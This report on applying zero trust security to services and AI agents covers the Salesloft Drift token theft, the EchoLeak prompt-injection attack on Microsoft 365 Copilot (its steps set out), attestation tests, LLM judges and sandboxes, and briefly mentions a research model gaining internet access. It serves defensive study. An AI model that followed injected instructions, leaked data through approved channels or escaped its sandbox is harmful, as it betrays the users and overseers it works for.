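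Google can read a service's code before giving the service an identity. BeyondCorp can establish that an engineer has the right password and an updated laptop, but it can't review in advance what she is going to do. The paper describes Google's approach as authenticating a service by its code and configuration instead of by the people who deployed it. Reviewers miss flaws, though, and an attacker who controlled the build system could get malware approved.

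BeyondProd also keeps track of the person behind a request. Suppose that a woman opens her mailbox in a web application. The application's front end verifies her login and receives a short-lived ticket with her identity, which it forwards to the storage service. Before storage releases any mail, it checks that

- the front end has a valid certificate, which also shows that it runs on a trusted machine and has passed the code checks;
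- the front end may call storage and present tickets;
- the ticket is valid; and
- the woman named in the ticket may read the mailbox.

Without the ticket, storage would have to release any mailbox the front end requested, and an attacker who tricked the front end could read everybody's mail. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. The ticket only limits the damage, because an attacker who fully controls the front end can still misuse the tickets of anyone using it at the time.

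Google also kept a perimeter. All outside requests enter through a layer of servers that absorbs floods of hostile traffic, and the paper calls this good practice for cloud systems.

### NIST's rules for services

BeyondProd runs largely on software that Google wrote for itself, but the design that Chandramouli and Butcher published in September 2023 is meant for ordinary organizations. It puts a small program called a sidecar proxy next to each service to intercept everything the service sends or receives. The proxies are the policy enforcement points, and a central system distributes their rules. Engineers call this arrangement a service mesh. With it, programmers don't have to build the checks into every service, where one of them might make a mistake. Butcher works for Tetrate, which sells this kind of software.

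The design has five requirements. Services must encrypt their connections wherever they run, authenticate each other, and check that the calling service is allowed to make the request. They must also authenticate the person behind the request and check that this person is allowed to take the requested action. Both the person and the program need permission at every step in a chain of calls, whereas the 2020 guide mostly treats them as a single subject.

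Chandramouli and Butcher would ideally have services authenticate each other for every request, but they consider that too slow. Services instead authenticate when they open a connection, which should last no longer than the certificate is valid, or as little as 15 to 30 minutes. An employee who had to log in every 30 minutes would soon look for a way around it, but a service that runs around the clock can prove its identity that often, or 48 times a day.

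Identity rules are also easier to read than firewall rules. In one example from the guide, a network rule allows one block of IP addresses to call another on port 8080. The identity rule names the two services and can limit the caller to reading public pages. It also stays valid when the company moves either service to another cloud. AstraZeneca's unexplained firewall rules would have been easier to understand in this form.

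The guide recommends keeping network rules, partly because regulations such as the card industry's standard still require them. It also recommends making these rules looser and more stable, and putting the detailed restrictions in the identity rules.

Its requirement to authenticate people rests on the doubtful assumption that "all application requests are triggered by user actions". No user triggers a nightly backup, so its requests carry no user's ticket, and the company has to rely on the limits it has placed on the backup service itself.

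### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Workload identities are easiest to use within one organization. Services at different companies often rely on tokens that work for whoever holds them. In August 2025, attackers used a large collection of these tokens to copy data from many companies in about ten days.

Drift is an AI chat program that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. They approved the connection through OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another without the user's password. Drift received an access token to present with its requests and a refresh token to obtain new access tokens. Its maker, Salesloft, therefore held tokens for all these companies.

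Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of the security firm Mandiant, which investigated. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft stored its source code. They copied code and secrets, then got into Drift's systems at Amazon and took the customers' tokens. Salesloft has not explained how they got into the GitHub account.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens to export data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. The attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection, which gave them access to a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially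 compromised.

Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reported the following month that fewer than 40 had come forward. The 700 include some that the attackers tried and failed to enter, so the number that lost data is unknown.

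The tokens had three weaknesses:

- **Broad scope.** Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company, used Drift to let website visitors contact it. With Drift's credential, the attackers could list every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account and export the text of its support cases, which took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Passing on a visitor's question shouldn't require access to all the old cases. Customers had pasted credentials into some of them, and Cloudflare found and replaced 104 of its own tokens in the stolen text.
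- **Long life.** Zscaler, a security company, had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons. It planned to retire its token at the end of August, so the token still worked when the attackers tried it.
- **No binding to the holder.** Salesforce accepted the tokens from the attackers' computers as readily as from Drift's. At Okta, another security company, the attempts failed because Okta had restricted its Salesforce account to a list of approved network addresses.

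Okta and Zscaler make an unusually useful comparison because the same attackers tried the same kind of token against both. A rule about location stopped a credential that would otherwise have worked, which is slightly awkward for zero trust, although NIST's tenets permit such rules. Okta's security chief said many companies skip this rule because setting it up takes days or weeks of work with each supplier, and some suppliers don't support it.

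Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) recommends a method called DPoP, which Okta also builds into its products. The application has to prove with each request that it holds a certain private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. DPoP might not have stopped the theft, because the attackers were inside the systems that held the tokens and could have taken the keys too if Drift had kept them there. If the keys had been locked in a chip, the attackers would have had to work through Drift's own machines.

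Narrowing a token's scope is a safer remedy than shortening its lifetime, because it limits the loss however the thief gets in. A shorter lifetime would have helped Zscaler, but it does little against a thief who has a fresh token and needs only three and a half minutes.

A similar attack hit Klue, which sells business intelligence, in June 2026. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers got in with an old credential, took OAuth tokens, and used them to copy customers' Salesforce data. At least five security companies were among the victims, including Huntress, which later investigated the stolen Microsoft sessions. A group called Icarus claimed responsibility, but SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the thefts at both Drift and Klue to ShinyHunters.

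### What carried over from people to services

Explicit authentication, least privilege and not trusting a request because of its network location all apply to services with little change. Short-lived access suits services better than people because renewing it doesn't interrupt anyone. Phone codes have no direct equivalent for services, but attestation plays a similar role by providing evidence separate from the service's own credential.

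These principles carry over well to services because a service's behavior is fixed by its code, which is not true of an AI agent in the same way. People's work changes from day to day, often for good reasons that the policy engine has no data on. The payments service, by contrast, makes only the kinds of call its programmers wrote into it. An administrator can list them, and a call that isn't on the list probably comes from a mistake or an intruder. Once the company has verified that it is dealing with the payments service, and which version of the code is running, it can predict much of what the service will do.

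Proving a service's identity doesn't protect against flaws in its code. If the payments service has a flaw, an attacker may be able to make it send requests its programmers never intended, using its valid certificate. Other services can then refuse only the requests that payments isn't authorized to make. An attacker on the same machine might also try to steal another workload's private key. SPIFFE assumes that the machine isolates its workloads well enough to prevent this, and leaves each organization to ensure that it does.

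## Which principles carry over to AI agents, and which do not?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools on behalf of a person or organization. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The agent takes in instructions, fetches any further information they require, processes it, may take an action, and returns a response. It may call its language model many times during one task, with new material each time.

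Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads incoming email, looks up the matching orders and schedules payments. Unlike an ordinary payments service, it has no fixed list of calls, and nobody has written down everything it might do when a supplier disputes a bill.

Engineers developed zero trust for employees with laptops. A principle carries over to AI agents if the reason for it doesn't depend on the subject requesting access being human or predictable.

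| Principle | Reason for it | Does the reason need a human or predictable subject? | Result for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trust from location | An address doesn't show who is asking | No | Holds unchanged |
| Verified identity | Rules and records need a name, and a name helps predict behavior | Only for prediction | Holds, but predicts less |
| Device health | A tampered machine can misuse a genuine login | No | Becomes attestation of model, prompt and tools |
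| Proof of human presence | A thief may have the password | Yes, a human | Fails, and passes to the person responsible |
| Least privilege | It limits the damage from errors and attacks | No, but choosing the privileges does | Holds, but is hard to set |
| Behavioral baseline | Unusual requests may come from an intruder | Yes, a predictable subject | Weakens |
| Assume breach | Some attacks will succeed | No | Extends to the agent itself |

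### Location, identity and attestation

The principle that location alone is no reason to trust something carries over to agents. A packet's source address doesn't show who sent it or why, so the payment system should check the invoice agent's requests like any others, even if the agent runs on a server in the company's own data center. The principle also applies to what an agent reads. An agent shouldn't follow instructions in a document just because it found the document on the company's systems, which also hold text written by outsiders, such as a stranger's email in an employee's mailbox or a supplier's contract on the company's drive.

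A company still needs verified identity to know which agent is making a request, so it can apply the right rules, and to trace afterward which agent did what. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the identity of whoever operates it. Workload identities can already do much of this. But an agent's identity is a poorer guide to its behavior than a payments service's is. The invoice agent can run the same code and model two days in a row and behave differently, because it reads different emails each day, some of them written by strangers.

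Google's BeyondCorp checks whether a laptop's software is up to date, because malware on it can misuse a genuine login. Agents need checking for the same reason, but a company has to inspect the model, the tools, and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the agent). Someone who swaps any of these can change what the agent does without touching its key or certificate.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built such a check and attacked it. They simulated eight organizations, each with a team of agents for university offices such as admissions and financial aid. ATI records each agent's approved model and tools, along with a hash of its system prompt. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a word of the prompt. Before the model runs, separate code compares the current setup with the record and refuses the request if anything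 differs. Other checks cover the sender's signature and certificate, and certain attempts to read or change data.

Nguyen and Husain tried each attack in five wordings on five models, three times each. The table gives the share of attempts that failed.

| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider sends a request with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Someone swaps in a different model | 0% | 100% |
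| Someone replaces a tool with a tampered one | 79% | 100% |
| Someone rewrites the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| One organization orders a change to another's records | 15% | 71% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% |
| One request gathers private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

The perfect scores are unsurprising, because two fingerprints either match or don't. The check is still useful, because the substitute model performed the task normally and nothing in its behavior revealed the swap. Without attestation, the swap succeeded every time. The checks took well under a thousandth of a second and didn't interfere with normal tasks, which succeeded 91 percent of the time without them and 92 percent with them.

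The average across all 14 attacks rose from 43 to 84 percent, but that figure depends on which attacks were included. The agents ran on small, older models. A panel of five AI models judged the results, four of which were also being tested. In real use, ATI would also rely on the caller's machine to report truthfully what it is running, and an attacker who controls the machine can prevent that.

Attestation made no difference to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that an AI system reads and the system follows it as an instruction. The model, tools and system prompt are all still the approved ones, and the hostile text arrives with the data. Resistance depended on the model. One stopped 93 percent of the attempts, while two stopped none. Newer models may do better, but even 93 percent is poor protection for an agent that reads mail from anyone. If each hostile email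 independently had a 7 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

*1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52 percent*

### People, privileges and habits

Companies ask employees for a code from their phone at login because a thief who has an employee's password probably doesn't have her phone as well. The code is evidence that the employee is present. No person is present when an agent logs in, so if the company gives the agent the secret that generates the codes, the codes prove only that the agent holds two secrets instead of one.

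The company can still ask for proof that a responsible person authorized the agent. The employee can use a hardware key when she hands over the task, and again for the few most important steps, such as a payment to a new bank account. Enterprise Security Tech reports that CISA and partner agencies recommend treating every agent as a distinct identity with tightly limited privileges. A commentator quoted in the article adds that every agent should have a human owner who approves what it can do and which systems it can access.

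Asking the owner for approval too often defeats the purpose. NIST compares it to an attack that floods an employee with login requests until she approves one to make them stop. If the invoice agent made 300 requests an hour and asked about each, it would interrupt its owner every 12 seconds, and she would soon approve without reading. An agent could also use its questions to ask for a password. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, warns developers against using questions to collect sensitive information.

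Least privilege matters at least as much for agents as for people. NIST's post warns that agents given broad access may use unexpected tools or data and end up deleting entire datasets. Even an agent with narrow access may widen it by exploiting a flaw or finding a forgotten credential. Deciding what access to grant is difficult, and Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

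An administrator can write a reasonable list of the records the invoice agent needs. But if a manager asks an agent why costs rose last quarter, the answer might be in the contracts, the payroll or the shipping records, and nobody knows which until the agent starts looking. If the administrator gives the agent access to all three, it probably has much more access than it needs, but if she gives it none, it will keep asking, and the person who approves its requests will get tired of them.

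A compromise is to grant access in small pieces as the work goes on. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to the OAuth standard, lets an agent request permission for something as specific as one payment of $400 to one supplier. This suits actions that are easy to describe. It helps less with research, where the agent may have to read a file to find out whether it needed it.

Behavioral baselines lose more of their value. An alarm is reasonable when an employee suddenly opens far more records than usual, but an agent that summarized 20 contracts yesterday may need to read 5,000 today because somebody asked it a different question. Nguyen and Husain found this problem with the attack that gathers private data from two offices. A legitimate task that needs both offices looks exactly the same, so ATI lets the request through and flags it for review. A baseline is still useful for an agent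 with a narrow job, because something is probably wrong if the invoice agent opens a personnel file.

Assuming breach means designing as if an attacker were already inside. Rose and colleagues reasoned in NIST's 2020 guide that an attacker who gains nothing from network location has to compromise an existing account or device. An attacker may not need to do either to misuse an AI agent. If the invoice agent follows an attacker's instructions in a supplier's email, its account and server are intact and no malware is running. Designers have to plan for the agent itself acting against the company in the middle of a task. The same plans help when no attacker is involved and the agent has misunderstood its job.

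### The confused deputy

Long before AI agents, users could get a program to use its valid credentials for things they weren't allowed to do themselves. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an incident at a company that sold time on a shared computer. The company's compiler, a program that translates human-written code into code a machine can run, had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive its debugging notes. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the protected directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with the notes.

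Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It held authority from both the company and the user, and when it opened a file it had no way to indicate which of them it was acting for. Checking its identity would not have helped, since it was the genuine compiler. Hardy proposed that the user pass the compiler the right to write to a file along with the file's name. A user who lacked that right could not pass it on.

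An agent is harder to protect than the compiler. The compiler received the file name in a known place, so a better system could have checked it against the user's rights. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text. Developers train models to ignore instructions in the email, which makes the right behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it. When the agent then submits an invoice for payment, the payment system can't check whether the employee's request or a sentence in the email led to it.

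Booth and colleagues suggest recording where each prompt and piece of data came from, so that access rules can take it into account. For example, a company might decide that once the agent has opened an outside email, it can't change any supplier's bank details for the rest of that task. This rule would work even if the email completely fooled the agent. But suppliers often announce new bank details by email, so somebody would have to enter those changes by hand.

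NIST had warned of this kind of attack in 2020, in Section 5.7 of its zero trust guide, which covers AI and other software agents that manage security on a company's network. Rose and colleagues wrote that an attacker who can interact with such an agent might trick it into giving him more access or performing a task for him. They also wrote that an agent might need only a key where a human administrator would need a second factor, and they described agent authentication as an open issue.

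The guide covers only agents that help run the zero-trust system, a much smaller group than the agents companies use now. It recommends regular retuning to reduce an agent's mistakes, such as treating an attack as normal activity, but offers no specific defense against attempts to trick an agent.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. They called it EchoLeak. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. In general terms, the attack worked like this:

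1. An outsider sends an employee an email. Part of it is meant for Copilot but reads like advice to the employee, which gets it past a filter for prompt injection.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about her work. Copilot searches her mail and files, and picks up the outsider's email along with confidential material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions in the email and puts confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer.
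4. The employee's browser tries to load the image and so sends out the address, including the information. Images could come only from approved sites, but the researchers found a Microsoft service on the approved list that would pass the request on to the attacker.

The employee didn't have to click on anything. Every identity in the sequence was genuine, and Copilot read only what she was allowed to read. A policy engine that checked each request separately would have had no reason to refuse any of them.

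The attack needed text from an outsider, access to private data and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these stops it. An assistant that can't read outside email or private files isn't much use in an office, so blocking the ways to send data out usually sacrifices the least usefulness. The block has to cover approved services too, because this attack sent data through one. Copilot was only answering questions, so the attack relied on an image to get the data out. An agent that can send email could leak the data without one.

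### Borrowed access and an agent's own identity

EchoLeak put everything the employee could read at risk because Copilot worked with her access. Delegation, in which one subject passes some of its authority to another that acts for it, can grant much less access than that.

The easiest way to delegate is to let the agent use an employee's account. According to NIST's post, people commonly give agents their passwords or run them on their own computers under their own login. If a finance manager does this, the logs show that she made a payment she may never have seen. The agent can also reach everything she can. If she has access to 40 systems and the agent needs only three of them to handle invoices, an attacker or an accident could still affect the other 37 through the agent.

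The alternative is to give the agent an identity of its own and narrower rights. Its token can name both the agent and the manager, and a request succeeds only if both of them are entitled to make it:

*access = manager's rights ∩ agent's rights*

The symbol ∩ stands for what the two sets have in common. The manager can't use the agent to get around her own limits, and the agent can't use her access for anything outside its job. Google's BeyondProd already required permission for both the service and the person behind a request. Separate identities also let the company cut off the agent without locking out the manager. NIST's post adds that many agents exist only briefly and that their credentials should expire just as quickly. Credentials that stay valid after they are needed can be stolen and misused, as happened with the Drift tokens.

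This arrangement limits what a confused deputy can do, but it doesn't stop the agent from being fooled. Because the manager and the agent are both allowed to pay invoices, a forged invoice that fools the agent passes both checks. Booth and colleagues also warn that an agent can combine data from many places. A manager may be allowed to see sales by region and the staff list for each region. If a region has only one salesperson, a report that joins the two reveals that person's sales. Access rules for the separate files don't determine who may see the combined data.

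These identities are harder to arrange outside a company. An online shop has little control over a customer's agent, and if she has given it her password, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. FIDO, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at credentials for agents that would be tied to their users' identities, but NIST's post describes this work as early.

### Chains of agents

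Agents can delegate too. Suppose the finance manager asks agent A to close the month's accounts, A passes the invoices to agent B, and B has agent C update the payment records. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes rules for what should happen to the rest of the chain when one agent goes wrong.

They separate the authority that an agent has received, *D*, from the authority it may use at a given moment, *E(t)*. *D* can't grow along the chain. If A passes B only the right to read orders and write payment records, B can't pass C the right to read mail. The basic rule is

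*E(t) ⊆ D*

which means that an agent may never do more than *D* allows, but sometimes has to do less.

At 10:00 nothing is wrong, and C may read and write. At 10:05 a monitoring system reports that A may be under an attacker's control. C's certificate is still valid and nobody has tampered with C, so a system that checks only C would let it continue. But C's orders came down the chain from A. Under Agent-ZTA, the policy engine checks that chain and applies the company's rules for this case, which might refuse C's next write but still let it read. If the monitoring system has stopped reporting on A, the engine also refuses the write.

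A problem with one agent can also affect the agents above it. If C reads a malicious document, the company can put that branch of the work into a "jail" mode, in which C might be allowed to read approved diagnostic files but not to write, publish or delegate. The engine also re-evaluates what B may do with work that depends on C. A fourth agent doing an unrelated task for A continues as before.

Khan and Syed reasoned through these cases but didn't measure how the design performs. The design relies on another system to notice the compromise, which is the hard part when the only sign is that an agent has read a cleverly worded email. It also can't reverse a payment that has already gone out. Refusing requests when information is missing is safer, but a broken monitor can then stop legitimate work.

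The problem they describe is real, though, and even systems built for agents can miss it. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, ATI checked a request's certificate and the receiving agent's setup only where the request first entered. It checked attempts by agents further along the chain to read and change data, but didn't inspect the agents themselves.

### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST published its concept paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The paper is mostly questions, including how zero trust applies to agents, how an agent can prove that it may act for someone, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds. Booth and colleagues want to build example systems from commercial products, as NIST did for zero trust, and to rely on existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE.

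They plan to start with agents that a company runs itself for office work, security or software development, and to cover agents from untrusted outside sources later. They also exclude systems that only retrieve documents to help a model answer questions. Read strictly, this would exclude the kind of assistant that EchoLeak attacked, even though such assistants have the same weakness.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk announcement. NIST's August post draws on those responses to argue that early users of agents are repeating old mistakes, such as sharing passwords, leaving keys unchanged and granting too much access. The post is convincing on these points, since attackers were exploiting all three mistakes before companies had agents. But it offers little on prompt injection, where established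 practice helps least.

The concept paper proposes applying the token guidelines that NIST finalized in September, among other guidance. Booth (2026) continued the series of posts in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. By mid-November, NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, had released a summary of the comments and was accepting more on a rolling basis, but the demonstration was still only a plan. The center's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".

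### A boundary that keeps something in

A company that can't predict what an agent will do with its access can still limit how far the effects spread. To do this it needs a boundary again, this time to contain the agent. The network firewalls of the 1990s were mostly there to keep attackers out. A boundary around an agent is closer to the original meaning of "firewall", a wall that stops a fire in one part of a building from reaching the rest.

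The usual form is a sandbox, a closed environment where an agent can run programs and change files without affecting anything outside. NIST's August post suggests one for agents that run on people's own computers. The invoice agent's sandbox might allow connections only to the mailbox for invoices, the order database and a queue of draft payments. If the agent follows an email's instructions to send the customer list to a stranger's server, the connection fails, even if nobody has recognized the email as malicious.

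The Target and SolarWinds breaches are good evidence for restricting outgoing connections in this way, but the restriction has to be physical or technical. Khan and Syed point out that their jail mode only refuses permissions, and that isolation requires a sandbox.

A sandbox is compatible with zero trust because nothing is trusted merely for being inside it. A machine inside the old perimeter could often use a file server without further checks, whereas an agent in a sandbox still has to prove its identity and its right to use the order database. A sandbox also contains much less than the old perimeter did, often one agent working on one task, so the company has a better chance of listing everything that should cross the boundary.

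AI developers depend on similar boundaries. OpenAI reported that in September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

Sandboxes also share some weaknesses with the old perimeters. Data can still leave through any connection the sandbox allows, much as it left through an approved service in EchoLeak. Sandbox software has flaws, and the models that took over the UK institute's hardened test network would be good at finding them. An agent also needs some access to be useful. The invoice agent must be able to add a draft payment to the queue, so a forged invoice can still produce one, and the person who approves the drafts has to notice the forgery.

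## Can each action of an AI agent be checked before it happens?

The invoice agent can still do damage from inside its sandbox through the few connections it needs. The main proposal of 2026 is to check every action separately, so that an agent with access to the payment system still needs approval for each payment. Fixed rules are enough for some of these checks, but several companies and researchers want a second AI system to make others, such as whether a payment matches what the employee asked for.

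### Google's Beyond Zero

Google's BeyondCorp assumed that a person was asking for access, at human speed, to one application at a time. Valente and Zalewski (2026), in *Beyond Zero*, argue that these assumptions no longer hold. An agent gets through far more data than a person could. The model they proposed in May makes a separate decision about each action on each piece of data, for people and agents alike. It has four components:

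1. Autonomous governance builds a model of the company. AI goes through personnel and project records to work out who people are, which person controls each agent, how sensitive each document is, and what everyone is working on. It might record that an employee's current assignment covers only customers A, B and C. It does this in advance, because there is too little time for such reasoning when a request comes in.
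2. Event intake collects records of activity from servers and laptops. For agents, these include prompts, plans and tool calls.
3. The reasoning engine allows an action, denies it or issues a challenge. Its fast checks compare stored facts with rules. Slower analysis looks for patterns, such as an employee who opens 500 percent more files than her peers.
4. The challenge infrastructure handles doubtful cases. A challenge asks for more evidence, such as a written reason, a touch of a security key, a selfie or a manager's approval. A containment takes away some or all of a person's access, and may last until the security team has interviewed her and her manager.

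Valente and Zalewski call the fixed rules the "floor" and the reasoning engine the "ceiling". Letting the engine only add restrictions would be sensible, because its mistakes could then delay work but not allow anything the rules forbid. But they depart from this when they imagine the engine waiving the security-key touch for someone who shows up at the usual time and place. An attacker who can imitate that person's routine would then face fewer checks.

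Another of their scenarios shows how much monitoring this would involve. An administrator looks up basic questions about a system that any experienced employee should understand, then carries out a rapid series of operations. The engine treats the lookups as a sign that somebody else may be using the account and asks for a security-key touch. This could catch an impostor, but it could also discourage honest administrators from looking things up, which is the kind of harm Spencer and Pizio feared from surveillance.

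### SalesGenie and the strategy document

The paper's longest example is about SalesGenie, an internal agent with permission to read sales reports. An employee who works only on financial-services accounts in the Northeast prompts the agent, which then tries to query a highly sensitive planning document in Google Drive.

Under BeyondCorp, the request succeeds. The employee and the agent both have valid identities, they are using an authorized machine, and both may read sales reports. The check does not cover which document the agent is requesting.

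Under Beyond Zero, the request goes through further steps:

1. The engine looks up the employee. Her risk score is higher than usual, because she has recently tried to reach material that has little to do with her assignment.
2. It looks up the document, which has the label "Highly Confidential" because somebody could use it for insider trading. Normally only the strategy and finance teams open it.
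3. It finds a rule that data with this label requires a matching work assignment. The employee has none, so the engine issues two challenges.
4. The employee has to confirm that she wanted SalesGenie to open the document. She then has to get approval from the team that owns it.
5. A slower analysis goes through her recent activity. If she fails the challenges and the analysis finds that she has been trying to get data out of the company, the system contains her.

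The example depends less on AI judgment than it seems to. A fixed rule in the third step triggers the challenges, and AI contributed earlier, by labeling the document and working out the employee's assignment. An ordinary sharing list on the document would also have stopped SalesGenie if its owners had kept the list up to date. Valente and Zalewski consider such lists too coarse, and in a company with millions of documents many probably are. But their floor then depends partly on labels that AI has written. If the AI labels the strategy document as routine, the rule never applies, and an auditor who reads only the rule won't see the mistake.

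Some of the protection also comes from investigating actions after they happen. Valente and Zalewski expect AI to shorten investigations from hours or days to minutes, which would help greatly against human intruders. But an agent that makes 300 requests an hour would still make 15 during a three-minute investigation.

### A vision without measurements

Valente and Zalewski describe scenarios but give no measurements, such as how many harmful actions the engine stops, how many legitimate ones it interrupts, how long a decision takes or what it costs. Adkins and Ramamoorthy wrote in July that early prototypes and deployments inside Google were improving the detection of access abuse, but they gave no figures either.

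The paper's numbers on scale are also hard to reconcile. Valente and Zalewski write that Google's older infrastructure is strained by having to authorize tens of millions of agent actions per second, but that Beyond Zero can mediate "thousands" of decisions per second. At 10 million actions and 5,000 decisions per second, the system would decide on one action in 2,000. Perhaps it reuses stored results for the rest, or one decision covers many actions. Either way, the paper doesn't explain how the system authorizes every action, as they claim it does.

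Google promised a series of papers like the one it published for BeyondCorp. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* found no dates for them, and no second paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026. InfoQ quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who likes the goals but calls the paper "aspirational" and notes that Google hasn't built all the components. Valente, who has since left Google, wrote that the company had long been well ahead of others in continuously authorizing actions at scale. Both may be right, since Google could have had the fine-grained checks for years without the AI reasoning that the paper adds to them.

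Smaller companies have a further problem because they rent most of their software, and an outside engine can check an action only if the software's maker allows it. Valente and Zalewski ask makers to support such checks and call for a standard way to trace each action to an agent, a person and a task.

### A successor to zero trust, or the rest of it?

The principle of zero trust extends to individual actions within an application, although the name Beyond Zero suggests that it covers only access to the application itself. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of complete mediation already covered every access, and in 2020 Rose and colleagues called for access rules as fine-grained as possible, down to the action in the request. Many zero trust products, and to a large extent BeyondCorp, control only access to the application.

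Deciding on each action separately therefore completes zero trust more than it replaces it. NIST allowed decisions per session partly to save time, and much of Beyond Zero is about making per-action decisions fast enough to use. Judging intent is newer. A trust algorithm can detect that an account is behaving unusually, whereas the reasoning engine is supposed to work out whether the employee wanted this action and whether her work calls for it. The proposal relies most on AI for this judgment, because nobody can write down the answer for every task in advance.

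### A language model as the judge

Google has started to sell a version of the idea. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, reported in November that the product was available as a preview. When an agent's model proposes to use a tool, a gateway intercepts the proposal and passes it to a second language model, which compares it with the user's request and with rules that the company has written in plain English. If the proposal fails either comparison, the gateway replaces it with a refusal, so the action never runs.

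In Google's example, a finance team's agent can search files, send email and delete drafts. One rule keeps unreleased quarterly results inside the company, so the judge lets the agent email them to the controller but not to an outside investor. Later the agent reads a planning document that contains a hidden instruction to delete a folder of drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. Ordinary permissions would have allowed it, since the agent may delete drafts.

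That last case is the best argument for a judge that understands language. Other uses need such a judge much less. For example, Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a rule against automatic refunds of more than $75, which a line of ordinary code could enforce exactly and with very little computation.

The judge can also make mistakes. Pogorelec quotes a Google engineer who warns that verdicts "may vary" and recommends testing the judge without enforcing its verdicts at first, and using other controls alongside it. The judge doesn't examine responses that a model streams word by word. It also reads the conversation history, and if this includes the planning document, the prompt injection hidden there could target the judge as well as the agent. Fooling both is harder, but the same trick may well work on two models trained on similar data.

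### AI agents as NIST's policy engine

Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, went further in October and replaced the whole policy engine with AI agents. One agent coordinates eight others, which specialize in areas such as identity, certificates and device condition. Each looks up the relevant rules and returns a verdict, a trust score *s* and its own confidence *c*, both between 0 and 1. Three core agents, for identity, certificates and threats, can each refuse a request outright. If none does, the system asks the supporting agents and computes a trust algorithm's total:

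*T = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + …) ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + …)*

It allows the request if *T* reaches the threshold for that part of the network, for example 0.85 for classified data. In one test, a drone asked to write to a classified network. Four agents gave it a trust score of 1, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95, so

*T = 3.30 ÷ 3.30 = 1*

A weakness of the formula is that confidence affects only how much each agent counts relative to the others. If all four had been just 10 percent confident, the total would still have been a perfect 1, because 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1. Requiring a minimum level of confidence would fix this.

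Roy and colleagues ran the system on 160 synthetic requests from a simulated military coalition and compared it with a program that applied the same rules written as ordinary if-then statements.

| | AI agents | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 95% | 100% |
| Bad requests allowed | 3 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Good requests refused | 5 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Time per decision, measured examples | 46 to 134 seconds | 0.0007 seconds |

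(The paper's own results grid adds up to 78 bad requests and 82 good ones, apparently because two of its numbers are swapped. The percentages fit 80 of each.)

The delay comes largely from running one small model on ordinary processors, and better hardware would shorten it. As built, the system handled at most 0.61 requests per minute, or about 880 a day.

The accuracy comparison is less informative than it seems. The test requests varied in things that rules can easily check, such as whether a certificate was valid or an update was missing, so the fixed rules could hardly fail. Roy and colleagues argue that AI agents are valuable for handling new threats and situations that no rule covers, but their test set wasn't designed to measure that. Testing that claim would require requests that the rules don't anticipate, with human experts deciding the correct answers.

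The system records each agent's reasons and the rules it consulted, which is more than many security products offer, but a written reason may not be what produced the verdict. The paper is also inconsistent about which agent refused a request from a drone that used a copied certificate. The text first describes the certificate agent as refusing it, while the results table shows that agent allowing it and the identity agent refusing. Roy and colleagues didn't measure whether the system gives the same answer to the same request each time, apart from a load test in which copies of one easy request all passed. They didn't test prompt injection either, although every agent reads the request and the retrieved rules as text.

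### When an action gives the agent new powers

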